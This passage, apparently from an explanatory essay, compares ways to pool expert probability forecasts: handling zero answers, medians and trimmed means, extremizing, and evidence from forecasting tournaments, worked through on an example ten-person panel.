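For the example panel, the best fit has a mean of −5.5 and a standard deviation of 4.2, and the pooled probability is about 0.40%. Replacing both zeros with about 0.001% would give the same result. In effect, the model derives a replacement value from the spread of the other answers. If the limit had been 0.001% instead, the pooled probability would have been about 0.24%, so the analyst still needs to know the limit.

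A related method, the probability plot, uses the fitted curve only to estimate the answers below the limit. The analyst plots the eight positive answers against the expected positions of the third to tenth values in a normal sample, fits a straight line, and extends it to the two lowest positions. This gives estimates of about 0.005% and 0.0006% for the missing answers, and averaging them with the eight real answers gives a pooled forecast of 0.45%. *Methods for Data Below the Reporting Limit* recommends this kind of method for estimating a mean when the shape of the distribution is unknown.

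Both methods need a known limit, a fair number of positive answers, and an assumed distribution with the right shape, even where it can't be observed. The example panel is weak on the last two. According to the same chapter, maximum likelihood can be badly biased with 5, 10 or 15 observations, even if the assumed shape is correct. A single bell curve also puts most answers near the middle, but only one panelist answered between 0.1% and 10%. The figures of 0.40% and 0.45% are close because both assume the same doubtful curve.

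Helsel and Cohn (1988) are more optimistic. In *Estimation of descriptive statistics for multiply censored water quality data*, they find that values reported as "less than" some limit often contain nearly as much information as exact measurements would have, even when the limits differ. This is plausible for average concentrations, since an amount between zero and a low limit can't change the average much. But an average of log odds depends on how far below the limit the true values lie.

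Other censored models use probabilities instead of log odds. They start from the beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that never produces an exact zero. *Zero-inflated Beta distribution regression modeling* (2021) stretches the curve so that part of it lies below zero, and records everything in that part as zero. *Extended-support beta regression for [0,1] responses* (Kosmidis and Zeileis, 2024) stretches it equally at both ends, so its model can also handle answers of exactly 100%. These models can help an analyst estimate the mean answer or study what kind of person answers zero, but they don't help with the logarithmic pool, because the hidden values below zero are not probabilities and have no log odds.

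### Treating the zeros as a separate group

A censored model assumes that everyone who answered zero belongs to the same population as the rest. A zero-inflated model, in the usual sense of the term, adds a second group whose members always answer zero, perhaps because they think the event is impossible. If this group makes up a share g of the population, and a share F of everyone else has an opinion below the limit, the probability that a random person answers zero is

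g + (1 − g) × F.

The analyst estimates F from the shape of the positive answers and attributes any surplus of zeros to the second group. In the example panel, the censored model puts about 19% of people below 0.01%, and two of the ten answers (20%) are zero, so there is no surplus. This is not an independent check, though, because the same two zeros helped determine the curve.

Ten answers are far too few to estimate g. With several hundred, an analyst could check whether the number of answers falls smoothly toward the limit or spikes at zero with very few just above it. A spike would suggest a separate group, but it could also come from people who round. The analyst could also check whether people who answered zero to one question gave unusual forecasts on others. Palarea-Albaladejo and Martin-Fernandez's software can similarly test whether samples with a zero in one component differ from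 the rest in their other components.

The model estimates how large the second group is, but not how likely its members are to be right, and the analyst needs that to pool the forecasts. Either the two people are right or they aren't, and for alternatives like these Tammet and colleagues average the probabilities. If there is a 20% chance that the two people are right and the event is impossible, and the logarithmic pool of the other eight is correct otherwise, the result is

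0.2 × 0% + 0.8 × 1.79% = 1.43%.

If the panelists who answered zero had a 50% chance of being right, the pool would be 0.89%. Oddly, the pool falls less when the analyst takes the zeros literally than when she reads them as one in a million, which gives 0.26%. To take them literally, she switched to averaging probabilities between the two groups, and that average is almost the same whether the zero group's forecast is zero or one in a million. The starting figure of 20% is just the share of panelists who answered zero, which is weak evidence about whether they are right.

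### Asking again

If the analyst can still contact the two people, she should ask what they meant, since no model can recover that from the number alone. Suppose one says "about one in a million" and the other says the question makes no sense. The analyst can then enter the first answer and drop the second person, which gives a logarithmic pool of 0.61% for the nine remaining people. If the second person had instead said the event was impossible, the analyst would at least know that the zero was meant literally.

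Asking again has its own bias. Morris points out that people tend to overrate unlikely events once they are prompted to think about them, so the new answers may be too high. A zero can also only move up, so questioning only the people who answered zero will raise the pooled forecast even if everyone's answers contain the same amount of error. It is fairer to ask everyone who gave a very low answer, or the whole panel, and to keep the original answers alongside the new ones.

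### What to report

An analyst working from published data usually cannot ask the respondents again, and has to choose a treatment without knowing what the zeros meant. Anyone who publishes a logarithmic pool should therefore report how many answers were exactly zero, how they were treated, and the result under at least two replacement values. The values should be far enough apart to cover what the respondents might plausibly have meant. If the smallest positive answer the form accepted was well above one in a million, that answer and one in a million would often be a sensible pair.

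It also helps to report the pool of the positive answers alone. With that and the share of zeros, a reader can use the formula above to work out the result for any other replacement value. For the example panel, the analyst could report that two of the ten answers were zero, that the logarithmic pool is 0.64% if the zeros are replaced with 0.01% and 0.26% if they are replaced with one in a million, and that the eight positive answers alone give 1.79%.

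## Do medians and trimmed means solve the problem?

An analyst who uses a median or a trimmed mean can leave the zeros in the data without choosing replacement values. Both methods limit the influence of outlying answers. This helps when the outliers are mistakes, but it can hide a real disagreement when they come from a second camp.

The median depends only on the order of the answers and the size of the one or two in the middle. In the example panel, the two zeros are the lowest answers, so the analyst could replace them with anything up to 0.1% and the median would still be 0.55%. What the two people meant would matter only if their zeros were really refusals or stood for something above 0.1%.

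The median is still zero if more than half the panel answers zero, so a majority can force the combined forecast to zero, as a single person can in the logarithmic pool.

With an even number of answers, the median is halfway between the two middle ones, so it also depends a little on the scale. If those two are 0.1% and 1%, the median is 0.55% in probabilities but 0.32% in log odds. With an odd number, the median is the middle answer on either scale.

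### How many bad answers a rule survives

The breakdown point of a rule is the share of bad answers it can survive. For probabilities, we can say a rule survives if its result stays between the lowest and highest good answers, whatever the bad ones are.

The linear pool has a breakdown point of zero. If nine people answer 0.1% and a tenth types 100% by mistake, the mean is 10.1%, about a hundred times what anyone else believes. The logarithmic pool also has a breakdown point of zero, since one mistaken zero makes the combined forecast zero. The median of ten answers withstands four bad ones, and on large panels its breakdown point approaches one half. A trimmed mean withstands as many bad answers as the analyst removes from each end, so trimming 20% from each end of a ten-person panel protects against two.

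These guarantees are useful against typing errors and careless participants. But no formula can distinguish a careless answer from a well-informed one that few people share, so a rule that limits the influence of four bad answers out of ten will limit it just as much when those four are well informed.

### The median jumps between camps

In the earlier panel with five people at 0.1% and five at 30%, the median is 15.05%, halfway between the camps. An eleventh person would move the median to 0.1% by answering 0.1%, or to 30% by answering 30%. The same answers would move the linear pool only to 13.7% or 16.4%, and the logarithmic pool to 1.5% or 2.7%.

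The median now falls in the larger camp, however far away the other one is. If the eleventh person instead chose any number between the camps, such as 5%, that number would be the median, and the other ten forecasts would matter only because they balance each other.

The jump can change a decision. In the earlier example of a $1 million precaution against a $20 million loss, an analyst who relies on the median doesn't pay for the precaution if six people answer 0.1% and five answer 30%, but she does if one of the six switches to 30%.

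Real camps usually include a few people whose answers lie close to the other camp's, which makes the median's jump smaller. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the most worried skeptic answered 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group answered 2.4%, so the median of all 22 people is 2.2%. It depends only on those two answers, although the groups' own medians differed by a factor of more than 100. One extra skeptic below 2% would lower the overall median only to 2%. But if the organizers had recruited twice as many skeptics as concerned participants, the overall median would have fallen well inside the skeptics' range.

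### Trimming the example panel

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. Removing answers from both ends until only the middle one or two are left gives the median, so *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* calls the median the most extreme form of this kind of trimming.

A winsorized mean is less drastic because the analyst changes the outermost answers to the nearest remaining answer instead of removing them. Winsorizing 20% at each end of the example panel changes the two zeros to 0.01% and the answers of 30% and 50% to 20%.

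| Share trimmed or changed at each end | Trimmed mean | Winsorized mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| 40% | 0.55% | 0.55% |

On a lopsided panel where a few high answers drive the mean, trimming lowers the result even though the analyst removes as many low answers as high ones. The first pair removed, 0% and 50%, averages 25%, far above the panel's mean of 11.1%, so the mean of the remaining eight answers falls to 7.7%. The next pair, 0% and 30%, averages 15%, which is again above the mean. Every further pair also averages more than the answers it leaves behind, so the result falls at each step.

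There is no obvious share of answers to trim. Raising the share from 10% to 40% lowers the result by a factor of 14, and the breakdown point doesn't tell us which share to use because nobody knows how many of the answers are bad. An analyst who chooses the share after seeing the answers can get almost any number between the median and the mean.

An analyst can also trim the answers before averaging log odds. Removing two answers from each end of the example panel eliminates both zeros, and the logarithmic pool of the other six is 0.55%. This is fairer than dropping only the zeros, which gives 1.79%, because it also removes the two highest answers. Winsorizing by the same share gives 0.53%. Neither method works if there are more zeros than answers trimmed or changed at the low end. Trimming only 10% would leave one zero, and the pool would still be 0%.

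Some analysts trim only one end. The Forecasting Research Institute's software, by Hickman and Jacobs, includes a "softened" mean that removes some of the lowest answers if the mean is below 50% and some of the highest if it is above. On the example panel, removing the lowest tenth raises the mean from 11.1% to 12.4%. Hickman and Jacobs acknowledge that this goes against the usual advice, but say it performs well when some forecasters are overconfident.

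### Keeping the densest cluster

*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2022) defines the highest-density trimmed mean as the average of the answers inside the shortest interval that contains a chosen share of them. The analyst can therefore remove more answers from one end than from the other. As she trims more, the result becomes more like the mode, the most common answer, whereas a symmetric trimmed mean becomes more like the median.

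| Share removed | Answers kept | Highest-density trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% to 30% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 0% to 20% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 0% to 10% | 1.6% |
| 40% | 0% to 1% | 0.20% |
| 50% | 0% to 0.1% | 0.04% |

On this panel the rule removes only high answers. The five lowest fall within a tenth of a percentage point of each other, so they look like a cluster, while 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% look scattered. If the rule removes half the answers, the result is far below even the median.

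The low answers are close together on a percentage scale but not in log odds, where any interval that includes a zero is infinitely long. In log odds, the shortest interval that holds five answers runs from 1% to 50%, and the mean of those five is 22.2%. The analyst could therefore remove half of the same ten answers and get either 0.04% or 22.2%, depending only on whether she measures distance in percentage points or log odds.

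On a percentage scale, the rule strongly favors a low camp. Suppose the low camp's answers range from 0.01% to 1%, and an equally large high camp's range from 29% to 31%. The low camp's answers differ by up to a factor of a hundred, while the high camp's are nearly the same. But the low camp's interval is about half as long, so the rule would keep the low camp.

Away from the ends of the scale, the rule can pick out a small group of similar answers far from the median. Suppose seven people answer 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45%, 55% and 65%, and three others answer 94%, 95% and 96%. The median is 50%. If the analyst keeps the densest 30%, she gets 95%, which would be the better forecast if the three know something and the seven are guessing.

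Powell and colleagues tested the rule on 462 geopolitical questions from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, and on 500 general-knowledge statements that people judged true or false. The table shows average Brier scores (lower is better).

| | Geopolitical questions | General-knowledge statements |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.098 | 0.171 |
| Mean of the middle 20% of answers | 0.084 | 0.171 |
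| Highest-density trimmed mean | 0.073 | 0.131 |

The densest cluster did clearly better than the middle of the panel on both sets. But Powell and colleagues chose how much to trim after preliminary calculations on the same data, which probably makes both trimmed means look more accurate than they are. And because the Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities, these results do little to help choose between 6.8% and 0.04% for the example panel.

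### When trimming improves calibration

One reason to trim is to protect against bad answers. Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014) argue in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* that trimming can also correct a pool that is underconfident or overconfident. They study forecasts of quantities such as inflation, where each forecaster gives a whole probability distribution.

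Suppose five economists each describe next year's inflation with a bell curve whose standard deviation is half a percentage point, and their curves are centered on 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. The variance of the linear pool is the average variance of the individual curves plus the variance of their centers, or 0.25 + 2 = 2.25. Its standard deviation is therefore 1.5 points, three times that of any one economist's curve.

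If each economist is well calibrated, this pool is too wide. The remedy is to trim the distributions with the lowest and highest centers. Removing the economists at 1% and 5% reduces the standard deviation to about 0.96 points.

When forecasters are overconfident and agree with one another, their pool is instead too narrow, and removing the outermost forecasts would make it narrower. Jose and colleagues suggest trimming the inside, which means discarding the moderate forecasts and keeping the outer ones. In the example, removing the economist at 3% raises the standard deviation to about 1.66 points.

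They tested both methods on the US and European Surveys of Professional Forecasters, which regularly collect such distributions from economists, and found that trimmed pools can outperform the linear pool. *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2020) reports that in the US survey, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, outside trimming helped with underconfident forecasts of inflation and inside trimming helped with overconfident forecasts of growth. Because the two questions needed opposite treatments even within the same survey, an analyst needs past results to know which to use.

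In *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts*, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) recommend a trimmed average over either the mean or the median. They model forecasters who rely too heavily on quirks of past data and are too sure of themselves. In this model, the mean's prediction intervals contain the outcome too often and the median's contain it too rarely. A trimmed average falls between the two.

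Taylor and Taylor's results show how much the best rule can depend on the direction of the forecasters' errors. They combined weekly forecasts of cumulative COVID-19 deaths in the US, the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The score in this table measures how far, in deaths, the forecast distributions were from the outcomes, so lower is better.

| | Low-mortality series | Medium-mortality series | High-mortality series |
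|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 129 | 758 | 7,988 |
| Median | 94 | 657 | 8,531 |
| Outermost 40% trimmed | 98 | 660 | 8,365 |
| Innermost 40% trimmed | 181 | 956 | 8,368 |

The median beat the mean by 27% on the low-mortality series, where the forecasts tended to be too high, but lost by 7% on the high-mortality series, where they tended to be too low. A few very high forecasts probably pulled the mean away from the truth in the first case and toward it in the second.

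These results don't carry over directly to a yes/no question, where each forecaster gives one number. As shown above, outside trimming lowers the example panel's mean of 11.1%. Inside trimming raises it, to 20% if the analyst keeps only the two lowest and two highest answers. Without a record of similar questions, she can't tell whether the mean should move up, down or not at all.

### Medians in the XPT

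The XPT organizers summarized each group's forecasts with medians. Medians suit the data well because the answers span many orders of magnitude and include some zeros, which the analyst can leave as they are.

The medians also did well on the tournament's short-range questions. They were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But this comparison with individuals doesn't show that the median beats other pooling rules.

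The organizers avoided part of the problem with camps by reporting separate medians for superforecasters and specialists. A single median for all 169 participants would have depended on how many of each they had recruited. But either group can itself be split into camps, and readers can't tell that from its median.

The medians for different causes of a disaster also may not add up to the median for the disaster itself. Suppose three people each put the chance of a disaster at 10%, but each attributes all of it to a different cause. The median for each cause is 0%, so the medians add up to 0%, even though the median for the disaster is 10%.

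### When the minority is right

In the earlier example of the lottery and the virus, the median is one in 100 million in both cases. That is right for the lottery, but for the virus it misses the warning from the tenth person, who looked up the genetic sequence. A median can also discard well-founded reassurance, for example if nine people fear a chemical leak and the tenth has just checked that the tank is empty. Trimming 10% from each end would also remove the tenth person's forecast in all of these cases.

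Powell and colleagues provide some evidence against the usual defense of medians and trimmed means, which is that lone dissenters are more often confused than brilliant. They looked for minorities by measuring skewness, which shows whether a set of forecasts has a longer tail on one side. Forecasts with a low average tend to have a longer upper tail because they can't go below zero, so the researchers subtracted the skewness that a beta distribution with the same mean and variance would have. The remainder indicated whether a minority was unusually far above or below the majority.

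Powell and colleagues then added this measure to a formula that already adjusted the mean, and used past outcomes to determine whether the forecast should move toward the minority or away from it. In both datasets, the forecast moved toward the minority. The average Brier score improved from 0.061 to 0.046 on the geopolitical questions and from 0.107 to 0.098 on the general-knowledge statements. They suggest that knowledge is often "lumpy", so a few people hold a decisive piece of evidence and the rest have only a vague impression.

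They acknowledge that informed minorities may not be the real cause of the pattern. As a rule of thumb, they recommend the method only with at least 30 past events and 30 forecasts per event. Human extinction has never happened, so an analyst can't use the method to find out whether people who are unusually worried or unusually calm about it deserve extra weight.

An analyst who reports the median can at least show the disagreement by also reporting the range of the middle half of the answers. On the example panel, the median is 0.55% and that range runs from about 0.03% to 17.5%. Readers who see both will know that a large part of the panel disagrees with the median, and can ask for their reasons.

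## When should a pooled forecast be made more extreme?

Linear pools, logarithmic pools, medians and trimmed means all give a result between the lowest and highest answers. If experts hold separate pieces of evidence that support the same conclusion, the right forecast may lie outside that range, because their combined evidence is stronger than any one expert's. Extremizing is meant to correct for this by moving the pooled probability further from a starting point, usually 50%.

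*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) gives the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once and estimate the probability that it is two-headed. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so the odds rise from 1 to 2 and both forecasters answer 2/3. If they watched the same toss, the best combined forecast is also 2/3. If they watched different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice, so the odds are 4 and the best combined forecast is 4/5. An analyst who sees only the two answers can't tell which case she is in.

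To extremize away from 50%, the analyst multiplies the pooled log odds L by a factor a:

new log odds = a × L.

This is the same as raising the odds to the power a. In the coin example, a factor of 2 turns odds of 2 into odds of 4, which is correct if the forecasters saw different tosses. If they saw the same toss, the correct factor is 1. If ten people each saw a different toss and all the tosses came up heads, the correct factor would be 10, and the forecast would rise from 67% to 99.9%.

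### How much evidence do the forecasters share?

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar generalize the example. They imagine all the information about an event as a large collection of small pieces, some in favor of the event and some against. The event happens if the pieces in favor outweigh the others. Each forecaster sees the balance of some of the pieces and works out the correct probability from it. Someone who has seen nothing answers 50%, and someone who has seen everything correctly answers 0% or 100%.

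The ideal combined forecast is the one a person would make after seeing all the information anyone in the group has seen. Suppose two forecasters have each seen 30% of all the relevant information and both answer 70%. Under this model, the best combined forecast depends on how much their information overlaps.

| Share of each person's information that the other also has | Best combined forecast |
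|---|---|
| All | 70% |
| Half | 77% |
| None | 92% |

The total amount of information matters too. If each person had seen only 10% of it, with no overlap, the combined forecast would be 87% instead of 92%.

Under this model, an analyst who cannot measure the overlap should still extremize more if the group is large, expert and diverse, and less if its members work together, use the same sources or face a very hard question. Satopää and colleagues use this to explain why teams of superforecasters, who know a lot and have already shared what they know, often need little or no extremizing.

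The same paper also proves that whenever forecasters have different amounts of information, moving their average slightly further from 50% is more likely to improve it than to make it worse. The average used in the proof is very similar to the logarithmic pool. The proof assumes that every forecaster is calibrated and that the event had a 50% probability before anyone saw any evidence. If forecasters are overconfident, their average may already be too extreme.

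Averages can also be too cautious for reasons unrelated to separate evidence. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, note that people tend to overestimate rare events, and averaging can't remove an error that everybody makes. Random errors near the bottom of the scale also raise the mean, since nobody can answer less than 0%.

### A factor based on the number of forecasters

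Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, derive a factor for analysts who don't know how much the evidence overlaps. It depends only on the number of forecasters, n:

a = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1).

| Forecasters | Factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 1.625 |
| 100 | 1.72 |

As the number of experts grows, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor approaches the square root of three, about 1.73. They chose the factor with the best worst-case guarantee, which makes it a compromise. For ten experts, the best factor ranges from 1 if they all have the same evidence to as high as 10 if their evidence is entirely separate.

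The theorem assumes that all the forecasters start from the same prior, each updates it correctly on their own evidence, and the analyst knows the prior. It also assumes that additional evidence has diminishing returns, in the sense that if two groups of experts both learn what one more expert knows, the first group does not become worse at predicting the second group's forecast.

This condition excludes cases where pieces of evidence are useless alone but decisive together. Suppose two people each learn one random digit, either 0 or 1, and the event happens if the digits differ. Both answer 50% whatever they learn, so no formula can recover the outcome from their answers, even though the two digits together determine it.

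The guarantee concerns squared error. Someone with all the experts' evidence could improve on the prior by a certain amount, and Neyman and Roughgarden calculate the share of that improvement the analyst is sure to get. With ten experts, their formulas guarantee at least 10% for copying a random expert, 18% for taking the plain average and 23% for extremizing the average. Typical results may be much better, but the theorem establishes only these minimums.

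The theorem is about averages of ordinary quantities. In one example, US economic growth has averaged 3% in the past, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1% for next year. The average prediction is 1.33%, which is 1.67 percentage points below the historical average. The analyst multiplies this gap by 1.42, the factor for three forecasters, to get about 2.36 points, and so predicts growth of about 0.6%.

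The same method can give impossible values when applied to probabilities. The example panel's mean of 11.1% is 38.9 points below 50%, and stretching that gap by 1.625 gives a probability of −13%. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tentatively proposed applying the factor to the average log odds instead, which always gives a result between 0% and 100%. He acknowledged that the theorem does not clearly apply. Hickman and Jacobs include this version in their software, with 50% as the fixed starting point. The worst-case guarantee does not carry over to log odds, so this version is only a rule of thumb.

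### Extremizing the example panel

The table shows the effect of the ten-person factor, 1.625, with a starting point of 50%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| Logarithmic pool, zeros set to 0.01% | 0.64% | 0.03% |
| Logarithmic pool, zeros set to one in a million | 0.26% | 0.006% |

Extremizing divides the linear pool by about 3 and the first logarithmic pool by about 23, because it moves forecasts more the further they are from 50%. This widens the gap between the two pools from a factor of 17 to a factor of 120. It also makes the choice of replacement value for zeros matter more. The extremized logarithmic pool, at 0.03%, is lower than seven of the ten answers, which is hard to defend unless the panelists have separate evidence against the event.

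A logarithmic pool that includes a zero stays at 0% whatever extremizing factor the analyst uses. Powell and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging the probabilities first and then extremizing the log odds of the mean, which are finite as long as the mean is neither 0% nor 100%. They chose this order because they knew of no principled way to pick a value to replace the zeros.

### The starting point decides the direction

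A low forecast isn't necessarily evidence against an event. Consider again the disease that 0.1% of people have and the test that multiplies the odds by ten when it is positive. Two doctors each see a positive result from a different, independent test of the same patient, and both put the probability of disease at 1%. With both results, the odds are 100/999 and the probability is 9.1%. If an analyst extremizes the doctors' average away from 50% with a factor of 2, she gets 0.01%, which moves in the wrong direction. She should have started from the 0.1% that both doctors started from. (As Neyman points out, tests may also err in the same cases, and then even 9.1% would be too high.)

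For a starting point with log odds L₀, the formula becomes

new log odds = L₀ + a × (L − L₀).

If L₀ is 0 (a probability of 50%), this matches the earlier formula. The next table applies it to the example panel, again with a factor of 1.625 and with the zeros set to 0.01% for the logarithmic pool.

| Starting point | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| No extremizing | 11.1% | 0.64% |
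| 50% | 3.3% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 11.9% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 38% | 0.48% |
| 0.1% | 72% | 2.0% |
| 1 in a million | 99.5% | 61% |

From a starting point of 0.1%, the logarithmic pool roughly triples instead of falling to a twentieth of its value. From one in a million, it rises to 61%, higher than any answer on the panel. The arithmetic is correct, because people who began at one in a million would have needed evidence of several thousand to one to reach an average of 0.64%. But an analyst can change the result this much by choosing a different starting point, with the same answers and factor.

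For events that happen repeatedly, the past frequency is a natural choice. Sevilla is more hesitant to recommend this than the factor itself, and does so only where the frequency has been fairly stable. An unprecedented event has no past frequency, and the forecasters may never have stated what they believed before they saw the evidence.

Adding more forecasters does not solve this. Suppose a thousand people with separate evidence nearly all answer 60%. If they started at 50%, their evidence favors the event, and together it makes the event almost certain. If they started at 70%, their evidence counts against it, and the event is almost impossible. *Robust forecast aggregation* (2018) shows more generally that, with many experts whose evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed, no pooling method does better in the worst case than always answering 50%.

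Peker and Wilkening try to estimate the starting point by also asking each person to predict the average of the others' forecasts. Someone who has learned nothing beyond the shared prior should forecast that prior and expect the others to average about the same. Someone whose evidence has raised their forecast should expect the others, who lack that evidence, to average less. Suppose people who forecast 60% expect the others to average 65%, and people who forecast 80% expect 75%. On a straight line through these points, the forecast and the expected average are equal at 70%, so the analyst takes 70% as the prior. If the actual average forecast is 62%, she should push it further below 70%, even though it is above 50%.

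They tested the idea on 910 sets of answers to true-or-false questions about science, state capitals, art prices and American football. The table shows how often each starting point would have moved the average in the right direction.

| | Start at 50% | Start at the estimated prior |
|---|---|---|
| 437 true statements | 416 | 270 |
| 473 false statements | 210 | 433 |
| All 910 | 626 | 703 |

The estimated prior did better overall but much worse on the true statements. Estimating the prior also requires everyone to share one, and evidence for the event to be as strong on average as evidence against it. For rare events, the estimate would have to be very precise, because an error of one percentage point could lead the analyst to confuse a prior of 0.01% with one of 1%. That would reverse the direction of the adjustment to the example panel's logarithmic pool.

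### Two camps may have the same evidence

Extremizing is justified when each person has evidence that the others lack. Two camps may instead have the same evidence and disagree about what it means. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the skeptics and the concerned participants remained far apart after eight weeks of reading and debate. By then, probably little important evidence was known to only one side.

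Some differences of interpretation do fit the information model. An earlier version, *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014), gives the example of two experts who watch the same campaign speech. One concentrates on what the candidate says and the other on how the candidate interacts with the audience. They use different parts of the speech, so it makes sense to add up what they noticed.

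However, the model requires each piece of information to point in the same direction for everyone. Suppose a technology has improved quickly for ten years without causing a disaster. One camp takes this as evidence that the technology is safe, and the other as evidence that it will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous. An analyst who adds up the camps' evidence would count the same ten years both for and against a disaster.

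The spread of the answers can also mislead her. Satopää and colleagues estimate the overlap in experts' information partly from how similar their forecasts are, since people with the same information should give similar answers. When the experts form two distant camps, this method could lead her to mistake a disagreement about theory for very diverse information, and so to extremize more when she has less reason to.

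In the earlier panel, with five people at 0.1% and five at 30%, the logarithmic pool is 2.0%. Extremizing it away from 50% by a factor of 1.625 gives 0.18%, close to the low camp's answer. Extremizing it away from 0.1% instead gives 12%. Either choice moves the forecast most of the way toward one camp, even though the analyst has learned nothing about which camp is right.

The camps may have started from different probabilities, in which case no single value of L₀ can represent both starting points. For example, the low camp could have begun at one in a million and moved up to 0.1%, while the high camp began at 50% and moved down to 30%. The low camp would then have seen evidence for the event, and the high camp would have seen evidence against it.

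If exactly one of two theories is right and the analyst has no idea which, the linear pool of 15.05% already reflects her uncertainty. Extremizing it to 5.7% would treat her doubt about the theories as additional evidence against the event. She could extremize within each camp before averaging the results, since people in the same camp interpret evidence the same way. But if all five members of a camp give nearly the same answer, they probably rely on much the same information, so there is little separate evidence to combine.

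### Looking for people who know more

Extremizing the mean leaves everyone's weight unchanged, so it can't help when a few people know something decisive and the majority is wrong. Powell and colleagues' skew adjustment, described in the previous section, tries to fix this by adding a term to the extremizing formula:

new log odds = a + b × (log odds of the mean) + c × (cube root of the excess skewness).

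Here b is the extremizing factor, a shifts the starting point, and a positive c moves the forecast toward the minority.

On the example panel, the excess skewness is about −0.68 because a beta distribution with the same mean and variance would have an even longer upper tail. The formula therefore treats the panel as having a minority on the low side, even though the four high answers look like the minority worth listening to. With the values that Powell and colleagues found suitable for their own data (about −1, 4 and 2), the forecast would be 0.0016%. They strongly advise estimating new values for each kind of question, and they recommend thirty answers, while this panel has ten.

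Other methods look for informed minorities by asking people to forecast other people's forecasts. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) presents one for cases where nobody has a track record. It is based on the idea that people with rare knowledge often know it is rare, so it gives each person a weight proportional to the gap between their own answer and the average they expect from others.

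Suppose ten people judge the statement that Jacksonville is the capital of Florida. Nine are guessing. Each of them answers 65% and expects the average answer to be 62%, a gap of 3 points. The tenth knows that the capital is Tallahassee, answers 2%, and expects the others to be fooled and average 60%, a gap of 58 points. The plain average is 58.7%, which is on the wrong side of 50%. Weighting each answer by its gap gives an average of 22%, even though nine of the ten people thought the statement was probably true.

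The method needs an extra answer from everyone, and it works only if the people who expect to disagree with the crowd usually know more. A conspiracy theorist also knows that most people disagree with him, so he would get a large weight for the same reason as the person who knows Florida.

It also can't favor either camp when each knows the other's forecasts well. Suppose five people on the panel forecast 0.1%, five forecast 30%, and each correctly predicts the average of the other nine. The low camp predicts 16.7% and the high camp predicts 13.4%. Everyone's own forecast is then 16.6 percentage points from the average they predict, so everyone gets the same weight and the result is the linear pool of 15.05%.

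## Which pooling rule has been most accurate in forecasting tournaments?

On tournament questions, averaging log odds has usually been more accurate than averaging probabilities, and moving the result further from 50% has often helped. But the differences are small, and most of the evidence comes from questions where few sensible people would answer close to zero.

### Geopolitical questions

The best-known data come from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Competing university teams forecast hundreds of political, economic and military events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that IARPA wanted questions that were neither hopeless nor trivial, so it picked events that its question writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. A question about whether 100 million people would die in a nuclear war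 tomorrow would have been useless because nearly everyone would have got it right.

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared pooling rules on forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. An extremized logarithmic pool had the best Brier score. Without extremizing, the logarithmic pool beat the linear pool and the median but did worse than some more complicated rules.

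The extremizing factor with the best Brier score ranged from 1.161 to 3.921. That is a wide range, especially for forecasts close to zero.

| Pooled forecast | After a factor of 1.161 | After a factor of 3.921 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 3.5% |
| 0.64% | 0.28% | about 2.5 in a billion |

The second row starts from the example panel's logarithmic pool with the zeros set to 0.01%. Both factors fitted some of the geopolitical data, but on this panel their results differ about a million-fold.

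Anyone who fits a model of this kind has to replace the zeros first. But this research program's geopolitical data, described earlier, had no answers between 0% and 1%, so good results there don't show how to treat a zero on a form that also accepts answers as small as one in a billion.

In 1978 David Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 trivia questions, and the linear and logarithmic pools did about equally well. The individual probabilities were between 5% and 95%, where the two rules rarely differ by much.

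### Metaculus

Metaculus is a public forecasting website where anyone can answer questions and revise their answers until the outcome is known. One analysis compared the pooling rules on 847 resolved yes/no questions, half of which had 78 or more forecasters. It ran the comparison twice, first weighting all forecasts equally and then giving recent ones more weight. Lower scores are better.

| Pooling rule | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more | Log score, recent forecasts weighted more |
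|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.386 |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.128 | 0.114 | 0.368 |

The logarithmic pool beat the linear pool on every measure, but not by much. Its Brier score was 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the linear pool, which is about the difference between giving 34% and 35% to an event that doesn't happen. Putting more weight on recent forecasts had already improved the linear pool's score by 0.016, more than twice the gain from then switching to the logarithmic pool.

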